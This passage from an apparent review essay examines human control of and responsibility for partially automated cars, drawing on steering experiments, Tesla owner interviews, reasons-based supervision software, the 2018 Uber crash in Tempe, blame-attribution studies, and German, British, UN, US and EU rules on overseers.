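The third property is hard to achieve at Level 2. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical car whose marketing emphasises its autonomy. The car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and doesn't check whether they are watching, yet it requires them to stay alert throughout the trip. These drivers have full authority to intervene, but the design makes that authority harder to use.

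### Sharing the steering wheel

Designers can give drivers more control by changing how steering passes between them and the car. Ashwin George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared two methods in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel, and the driver feels the automation's force and can add to it or resist it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, and gradually takes over again about a second after the driver eases off the wheel.

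The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and sat at a steering wheel with realistic force feedback. Their car travelled along a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, so they could steer but not brake or accelerate. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming ones. After one fully manual trial, each person did four trials with each method, in random order.

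The automation failed silently in all eight of these trials by steering towards a motorcyclist. The researchers had told participants that the system might misdetect objects and cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. Participants therefore expected trouble, and they had to stay alert for less than two minutes at a time. The experiment provides evidence about how it feels to correct a car, but it doesn't test whether people would notice a rare failure after weeks of good driving.

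After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as whether the car had understood their intentions. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what happened at the wheel. They confirmed one, that drivers felt less understood the more they and the automation pushed against each other (p = .001). With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false positive, but this result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests (.05 / 15 = .0033).

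Drivers also reported having more control in trials where they reacted later to the failure (p = .014), the opposite of what was predicted. This result wouldn't survive the correction. If the effect is real, it is a reason to be wary of judging control by questionnaire, since a late reaction leaves less room to avoid the motorcyclist.

The automation couldn't understand anyone's intentions because it was following a prerecorded path. Participants who felt understood were responding to how well that path and the steering forces happened to suit them. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by softening the steering, without making the car more responsive to their reasons. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't prove a person has control.

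Shared control also did better on several behavioural measures. Drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist (p = .03 for the margin). The difference in reaction time is a little hard to interpret because the researchers detected the driver's response differently under the two methods. The time margin is better evidence because they calculated it the same way for both. The methods did not differ significantly in how much the driver and the automation steered against each other.

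Participants also rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so they need repeating. Ratings of responsibility were high under both methods, perhaps because the researchers had told all participants that they were responsible.

Shared control might be particularly useful for overtaking cyclists. A driver who feels the wheel begin to turn knows the car is pulling out before it has moved far. They could then steer the car half a metre further from the cyclist without cancelling the manoeuvre. With traded control, the driver would have to take over the steering completely to make the same correction. Nobody has tested this, and a quick correction could be harder if the driver and the car are turning the wheel against each other.

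### What Tesla drivers reported

Interviews with owners give some idea of how the two conditions work on real roads. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reanalysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early "beta" version of its Full Self-Driving system, both at Level 2. They left out four interviews conducted in German.

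To assess tracking, the researchers collected drivers' comments about four safety features. They checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes and whether the driver felt safe with it. More than 80% of the comments about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Comments about emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. Some drivers said these features had prevented a crash, while others described the car braking for no reason or failing to react to debris.

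Drivers sometimes objected even when a feature worked as intended. One driver's car stayed correctly in its lane but passed much too close to parked vehicles for the driver's comfort. This resembles the cyclist problem, because the car followed the lane markings but did not account for a person's reason for wanting more room.

No driver who described a malfunctioning feature felt good about it. This offers limited reassurance, because drivers could only report the malfunctions they had noticed.

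To assess tracing, the researchers looked at whether drivers followed Tesla's instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert and be ready to act. In the interviews, 39 people mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one. Some said they relaxed more with Autopilot than with the beta software, which they trusted less. Nineteen said they accepted responsibility for the car.

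Suryana and colleagues applied a lenient test of tracing. They treated the driver as the person who should answer for the car because Tesla assigns drivers that role, but a driver can keep both hands on the wheel and sincerely accept the blame without understanding what the software will do next. The interviews also concern older software, the participants were recruited mainly through online Tesla groups, and the questions weren't designed to measure meaningful human control.

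### Choosing the reasons in advance

To design a car that responds to people's reasons without waiting for their instructions, designers need to know which reasons to include. The 18 specialists who judged the cyclist scene also described what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues identified 13 kinds of reason, including safety, the law, travel time, fairness, comfort, emissions, local customs and whether other people can understand what the car is doing.

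Several specialists thought the car should cross the double lines and overtake the cyclist. Only the group's one legal expert said it should stay behind. The same reason could support either choice. Staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre, but following for a long time may make the cyclist nervous. One specialist observed that a car that accepted no risk would never move.

A list of reasons doesn't specify how to weigh them. The specialists put safety first and allowed some flexibility about the law, but this rough ranking would have to be much more precise before software could use it.

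### Software that checks the plan

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents software that checks the car's behaviour as it drives. It works alongside a planner, which finds a path, and a controller, which follows it. At every time step, it scores from 0 to 1 how well the car is serving a driver who wants to arrive soon, a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable, and a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their side of the road. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path.

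Each score is 1 until the car passes a limit, and then shrinks by about 18% for every further second or metre:

Driver = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10))

Cyclist = e^(−0.2 × (8 − d)) × e^(−0.2 × (s − 5))

Policymaker = e^(−0.2 × x)

Here *t* is the number of seconds the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist, and the driver's score starts to fall after ten. The distance to the cyclist in metres is *d*, and the first part of the cyclist's score falls when this is less than 8 m. The second part falls once the car has spent more than five seconds (*s*) within 8 m. The distance the car has strayed over the centre line is *x*. (The paper prints the cyclist's distance formula with its sign reversed, which would reward the car for getting closer. The version here follows a companion paper by the same team.)

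Suppose the car follows 10 m behind the cyclist and then overtakes, drawing level 14 seconds after it began following. At that moment it is 1.5 m from the cyclist and 2 m over the line, and it has spent less than five seconds within 8 m of the cyclist.

| Moment | Driver | Cyclist | Policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following for 8 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Following for 12 seconds | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
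| Alongside at 14 seconds | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| More than 12 m ahead, back in lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 12 seconds, the driver's score is e^(−0.2 × 2) = 0.67. This is below 0.7, so the car searches for another path. That path can now cross the lines, because the planner may temporarily lower the penalty for breaking that rule.

In a computer simulation, Suryana and colleagues compared the car's behaviour with and without the checking software. Without it, the car followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The driver's score fell to zero, and the cyclist's also declined, because the car kept coming too close. With the software, the car began replanning after 11.5 seconds, overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. All three scores returned to 1 once the car was back in its lane.

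This shows that the software can trigger a change of plan, but not that the change is right. No people took part, and the 17 seconds saved follow largely from assuming that a driver loses patience after ten. Suryana and colleagues leave open how the car should choose among new paths. They also say that a threshold can't capture a human driver's judgement of whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic or on a hilly road.

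The formulas have some odd consequences. A score falls below 0.7 about 1.8 units past its limit, so the policymaker doesn't object until the car is about 1.8 m into the opposite lane, though many people would say that a car either obeys a double line or doesn't. In the worked example, all three scores are below 0.7 while the car is alongside the cyclist. Applied literally, the rule would require another new plan at that point, when changing course could be dangerous.

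### Scoring whole paths

In a companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, address the choice among new paths. They average each party's score over a whole path and then combine the averages:

S = B × (w₁ × Policymaker + w₂ × Driver + w₃ × Cyclist)

The weights *w* add up to 1 and determine how much each party counts. *B* penalizes unequal weights and equals 1 when all parties count equally and 0 when the weights leave a party out.

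In a simulation, a car followed a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The car left a large gap only when the weight assigned to the cyclist was high enough.

Strangely, the method ranks the closest pass highest, although it is meant to respect the cyclist's reasons. The limits in the checking software may explain this. Passing at 2 m instead of 1 m raises the cyclist's score from 0.25 to 0.30. But if the extra metre takes the car from 1 m to 2 m over the centre line, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. At that moment, the wider gap would win only if the cyclist's score had nearly three times the weight of the policymaker's.

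The cause is the 8 m limit, which makes sense for a car behind a cyclist but not for one alongside. Any normal pass is so far inside the limit that an extra metre of clearance hardly counts, though it matters a great deal to the cyclist. A separate limit for sideways clearance, such as 1.5 m, would work better.

The penalty *B* doesn't help either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the score of every path by the same number and can't change which path wins. A car with fixed weights that nearly ignored cyclists would make the same choices with or without it. (The paper also miscalculates *B* in an example. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its formula gives 0.40, not 0.487.)

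Suryana and colleagues stress that they don't endorse breaking the law when an action that does so scores highly. They see the scores mainly as a way to expose conflicts between people's reasons. A regulator could also work backwards from a car's choices to the weights that might have produced them, without seeing the manufacturer's code. The regulator would need to observe the car in a wide range of situations, because many sets of weights lead to the same choice.

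An alternative is risk-weighted path planning. For each path, the software estimates the chance of hitting each person and how severe the injury would be. It multiplies the two, weights the result by how much that person's risk should count, and adds up the totals:

Cost = Σ (weight × chance of collision × severity)

In an invented example, a close pass has a 4 in 100,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, with a severity of 0.5. If everyone's weight is 1, the expected harm is 2.0 per 100,000 passes. A wide pass cuts the chance of hitting the cyclist to 1 in 100,000 but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a head-on crash, with a severity of 0.8 each for the passenger and the other driver. Its expected harm is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1, so the car passes close. If the cyclist's risk counts double, perhaps because the cyclist has no protection, the totals become 4.0 for the close pass and 2.6 for the wide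 one, so the car passes wide.

This method handles the size of the gap better because it measures danger directly. But it leaves out reasons other than injury, such as a cyclist's discomfort or respect for the law. Staying behind would probably be less dangerous than either pass, so the planner also needs to weigh the passenger's time. Suryana and colleagues cite critics of an existing planner of this type who say it isn't clear how its designers chose the ethical principles or resolved conflicts between them.

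### Who should set the priorities

Someone has to choose the numbers for all these methods, and the manufacturer's engineers will do it if nobody else does. Some philosophers have discussed ethics settings that would let passengers choose, for example, how much extra risk the car's occupants bear to protect other people.

One argument for ethics settings is that people disagree, as drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' simulator did about whether to sacrifice themselves. Settings would also help with tracing, at least if people understood what their settings did, because a particular person would have made the choice.

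A cyclist has no access to the settings of the car behind. If owners could choose those settings, many would probably put themselves first, as Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys suggest, and people outside the car would bear the extra risk.

Liu and Xu argue that society should agree on how cars choose between protecting passengers and protecting pedestrians, rather than leaving the choice to programmers alone. The strongest argument for this is that all road users share the risk, so they should all have a say. Common rules would also make cars more predictable, which would help a supervising driver recognise a fault.

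Agreement may be hard to reach, because responses to the Moral Machine differed between countries and such laws were unpopular in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys. Fixed rules also fit some situations badly. For example, society set the rule against crossing a double yellow line, but several of the specialists thought the car should cross it.

The two approaches can be combined by letting passengers choose only where they bear most of the consequences. In the checking software, the driver's patience could be a setting that a passenger in no hurry might raise from ten seconds to sixty. The driver's score would then fall below 0.7 after about 62 seconds instead of 12. The minimum gap to the cyclist should be the same for every car, because the cyclist bears most of that risk. These two kinds of choice won't always be easy to separate, since a patient passenger may frustrate the drivers queuing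 behind.

### Whether anyone is still in control

One objection is that the "driver" and "cyclist" in these formulas are models, not real people. The modelled driver loses patience after ten seconds even if the real one is happy to wait, and the modelled cyclist can't wave the car past. A car could therefore track the modelled reasons perfectly without any real person controlling it.

People also disagree about whether control requires a person to make a decision when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar dispute about weapons. Some writers insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while another believes that careful planning can be enough. Liu and Xu want a person to make the final decision in high-risk operations such as robotic surgery.

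Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control, because control doesn't require operating the machine at every moment. The people who set a car's priorities can control it if it reliably follows those priorities and they understand the consequences. A person in the driver's seat who can't react in time has less control than they do, even with a hand on the wheel.

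This reply is convincing for crash dilemmas, where a live decision would be little more than a reflex. Reasons people have thought about in advance are a better guide, even if the model of them is crude.

However, the reply depends on tracing as much as tracking. The modelled reasons need to come from real people, including cyclists, and someone must be able to correct them when they are wrong. If the engineer who chose the ten-second limit has left the company and nobody remembers the reason for it, the formula still runs, but nobody meaningfully controls it. At a minimum, the manufacturer would need to record who approved each limit, review complaints and near misses, and give someone the authority to change the software.

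In everyday conflicts, a person in the car often has time to intervene and may know something that the car's model of human reasons leaves out. The cyclist may have signalled for the car to pass, or may be towing a child in a trailer. The model should therefore set only the car's default behaviour, and the driver should be able to overrule it easily while it is still safe to do so. In a car without a steering wheel, a passenger could at least have a button to make the car wait behind the cyclist.

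## Who is held responsible for the car's decision

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to correct it. Neither braked in time, but prosecutors charged only the operator.

### The Tempe crash

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car was going about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg and 39 mph when it hit her.

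| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any braking |
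| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

Whenever its classification of Herzberg changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay before hard braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not to make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

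The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. They looked down again from about six seconds before the impact until one second before. On the previous lap, they had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and still prevent the crash. It seems to have calculated this by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact. This understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that keeps its speed. When the car came out of a bend with Herzberg in plain view, it was 74 m from the point of impact and could stop in about 21 m, so the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking hard.

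That is enough for a typical reaction time of 1.5 seconds, but some drivers on the Gothenburg test track saw the obstacle and still hit it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, although Volvo's simulations suggest this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

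The investigators listed two further factors. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement, and Arizona had done too little to oversee testing. The NTSB investigates causes to prevent future accidents and doesn't assign legal fault. US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

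Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation from 28 July 2023 and required the operator to compensate victims for economic losses.

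### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame for something they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, though in this case the blame falls on the operator and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it contained too much water. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a key tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also left a faulty filter unrepaired for weeks. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

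People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

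A moral crumple zone is most likely to form when an accident is sudden and public, and when the operator looks as though they could have prevented it. The Tempe crash fits this description. Video of the operator looking down was on television within days, and the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. The NTSB first described the software failures two months later.

The operator had some control, with a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to react, but was watching television instead of the road. Uber arguably had more control over whether the operator paid attention, since it could have kept the second operator or checked the videos. The criminal case therefore held one person responsible for a failure that two parties shared, but that doesn't make the operator blameless. Uber also faced some consequences, since it paid a settlement and most of the NTSB's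 criticisms concerned the company.

### How people divide the blame

Elish picked a few accidents to illustrate an idea, so these cases can't show how often the public blames the wrong party. Awad and Levine (2020) tested part of the idea in five experiments, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to correct the first one's errors. Each driver could be a person or a machine. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for a pedestrian's death. In the first three experiments, they also rated how much each had caused it.

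In some versions the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver intervened and killed the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. In other versions the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, as in Tempe. In these versions both drivers made a mistake, and participants blamed the person more than the machine.

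| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A description of an avoidable death | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | A description of an avoidable death | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A crash dilemma in which five people died instead of one | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | A mock newspaper article about an avoidable death | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | A mock newspaper article about an avoidable death | 2.6 points |

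The fifth experiment was the only one with a representative sample of the US population, so it gives the best estimate of public opinion. On average, participants gave the machine about 66 points and the person about 69, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .003). Awad and Levine warn that juries might let manufacturers off too lightly and that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. The early experiments support this worry much better than the last one does.

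The stronger evidence for a moral crumple zone is that a machine received less blame when it had a human partner. In the first experiment, a machine doing the main driving received a blame score of 57 when a person was supposed to correct it and 68 when a second machine was, even though it did the same thing in both cases.

Only the third experiment concerned an ethical decision. Participants gave low ratings overall, perhaps because they disagreed about whether staying in lane was a mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported no difference between person and machine in these dilemmas. It estimated the difference separately for main and second drivers and used a stricter threshold for significance. Its two estimates average about 3.7 points, so the two versions' results are closer than they appear.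 The earlier version also reported that people assigned some blame even to the passenger of a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving.

Blame should presumably depend on whether the person could have prevented the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five descriptions of a driver whose car suddenly demanded a takeover. The driver was either watching the road or distracted, briefly or for longer. Distracted drivers had either chosen to do something else, such as reading the news on the car's screen, or let their minds wander. In every case the driver failed to take over and the car crashed.

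Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and less able to take control. Yet their ratings of a driver's ability did not detectably affect how responsible they held that driver. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference.

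Beckers and colleagues think that people should hold drivers less responsible when the drivers are less able to act. This is too simple, because drivers who pick up a phone have reduced their own ability to act, much as drunk drivers have. Daydreaming is a better test because nobody chooses to do it. However, the description of the long daydream may have been faulty, since the published text says it lasted "a few seconds", the same as the short one. A clearer experiment would describe an equally attentive driver each time and vary only how many seconds the car gave them to act.

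Newer studies suggest that people do consider control in some circumstances. Zhai and colleagues found in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) that people held humans less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found in three studies that blame depended on which party had broken a norm, not on whether that party was human. The more people blamed either party, the less they blamed the other.

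These findings are compatible if people judge how much control a driver has by the equipment in the car. Beckers and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people blamed the manufacturer more when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override switch. A supervising driver may have a steering wheel but too little time to react, which is harder to notice than a missing wheel. However, all these participants read about invented crashes, while a real jury would hear expert evidence about what the driver could have done.

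### What the law asks of the overseer

The law can assign responsibility before a crash happens, and Germany has gone furthest in specifying how a car should choose between people. In 2017, its transport ministry's ethics commission published 20 rules that prohibit choosing between victims by age, sex or physical condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It wanted cars designed so that they would hardly ever need to hand control to a person abruptly.

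Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, sets binding requirements for driverless cars. A car must give human life priority over animals and property. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, its software may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The number of people at risk isn't a personal characteristic, so the wording doesn't settle whether a car may swerve towards one person to save five.

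Each driverless car in Germany must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. When the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it doesn't endanger anyone. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, but must switch the system off when it signals that this is necessary and contact the passengers after a safety stop.

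This arrangement puts a named person in charge of some everyday conflicts, such as whether to cross a solid line to get around a parked lorry. It probably wouldn't cover the cyclist scene, because the car could lawfully continue by staying behind the cyclist. The owner's insurance must cover the supervisor's liability, so a mistake needn't ruin the supervisor financially.

German law requires the fallback user of a Level 3 car to take over, even without a request, if it is obvious that the system can no longer drive properly. A user who is reading an email may miss a problem that would be obvious to someone watching the road.

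Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the fallback user a "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is active, this person isn't criminally responsible for how the car drives. A company takes on responsibility for the feature's behaviour. The user-in-charge must respond to a request to take over, and loses the protection when the time allowed to respond runs out. They also keep ordinary duties such as insuring the car. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government later set a target of bringing the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

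United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries apply but the United States doesn't, have separate rules for Level 2 and Level 3. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. The driver remains responsible, and the car must check that they are paying attention and warn them if they aren't. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. It must also deal with an imminent collision without relying on the driver.

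In the United States, states make most of the rules on who counts as the driver. In February 2026, no federal rule set qualifications for remote assistants, though California has since adopted its own standards. Under a separate California law that took effect in July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can send a notice to the manufacturer. The company is therefore held responsible for the violation, even if a remote worker's bad advice caused it. The freeway ban in November likewise penalized Waymo rather than any individual.

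Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The article doesn't apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, so someone supervising a Level 2 car can't currently use it to demand a better warning. However, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

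### Whether people can do what the law asks

These duties differ most in how much time they leave.

| Overseer | Main duty | Time available | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver, UN Regulation 171 | Watch the road and correct the car | No guaranteed minimum | Realistic for speed or a planned overtake, rarely for a crash dilemma |
| Fallback user, UN Regulation 157 | Take over on request | Normally at least ten seconds | Realistic if the car anticipates the problem |
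| Technical supervisor, German law | Approve or reject a manoeuvre | No fixed limit, because the car has stopped | Realistic if the car recognises that it needs help |

In experiments, drivers need seven or eight seconds to resume control well, which is less than the ten they are given. The German supervisor has even longer, and the car must refuse a manoeuvre the supervisor has approved if it would endanger someone. The driver and the supervisor can feasibly carry out their duties because each responds to a request from the car. But if the car makes a bad decision without detecting a problem, it sends no request, so neither duty applies.

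Only the supervising driver has to catch that kind of decision, and how much time they will have is less certain than for anyone else involved. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl to create a separate legal role of "supervisor". The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the car had given them adequate alerts and information about the road and the car's condition. If the car failed silently, much of the responsibility would shift to the manufacturer.

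The proposal would be harder to apply to ethical decisions. If a car passes a cyclist too closely, its sensors and software may be working as intended, so there is no fault to announce. A court would need to ask whether the driver could have known how much room the car would leave. A driver who couldn't see in time how small the gap would be might still share responsibility if the car had already passed three other cyclists too closely that morning and the driver had let it continue.

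### The case for keeping the driver liable

The best argument for holding drivers liable is that their attention still prevents crashes. Most drivers on the Gothenburg track avoided the obstacle, and the Tempe operator probably could have stopped in time. A driver who knows that the manufacturer will pay for everything has less reason to put the phone away. Awad and Levine raise a similar concern that people might learn to leave a machine's mistake uncorrected so that others blame the machine.

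Crash reports give this argument some support. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares news reports of crashes from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Speeding (24.0% versus 13.1%) and fatigue (18.5% versus 12.1%) were also more common in the crashes involving automation.

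Drivers can do something about all three. But the automation may have encouraged the distraction, in which case the figures also support better driver monitoring. Journalists may also be more likely to mention a phone when the car was partly driving itself, which is the bias Elish describes.

Holding the driver liable is also practical, because the driver is easy to identify and normally insured. An injured cyclist can then claim compensation without first proving a defect in a neural network. This is a good reason to let victims claim from the driver's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The case for prosecuting the driver on these grounds is weaker, because punishment is supposed to depend on what the driver did wrong.

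The threat of punishment can discourage someone from streaming a television show, but it can't make anyone react in half a second or stay fully vigilant for hours. In Tempe, it was fair to hold the operator responsible for watching the phone. But the operator's guilty plea did not address Uber's responsibility for removing the second operator, leaving the videos unwatched and disabling the emergency brakes.
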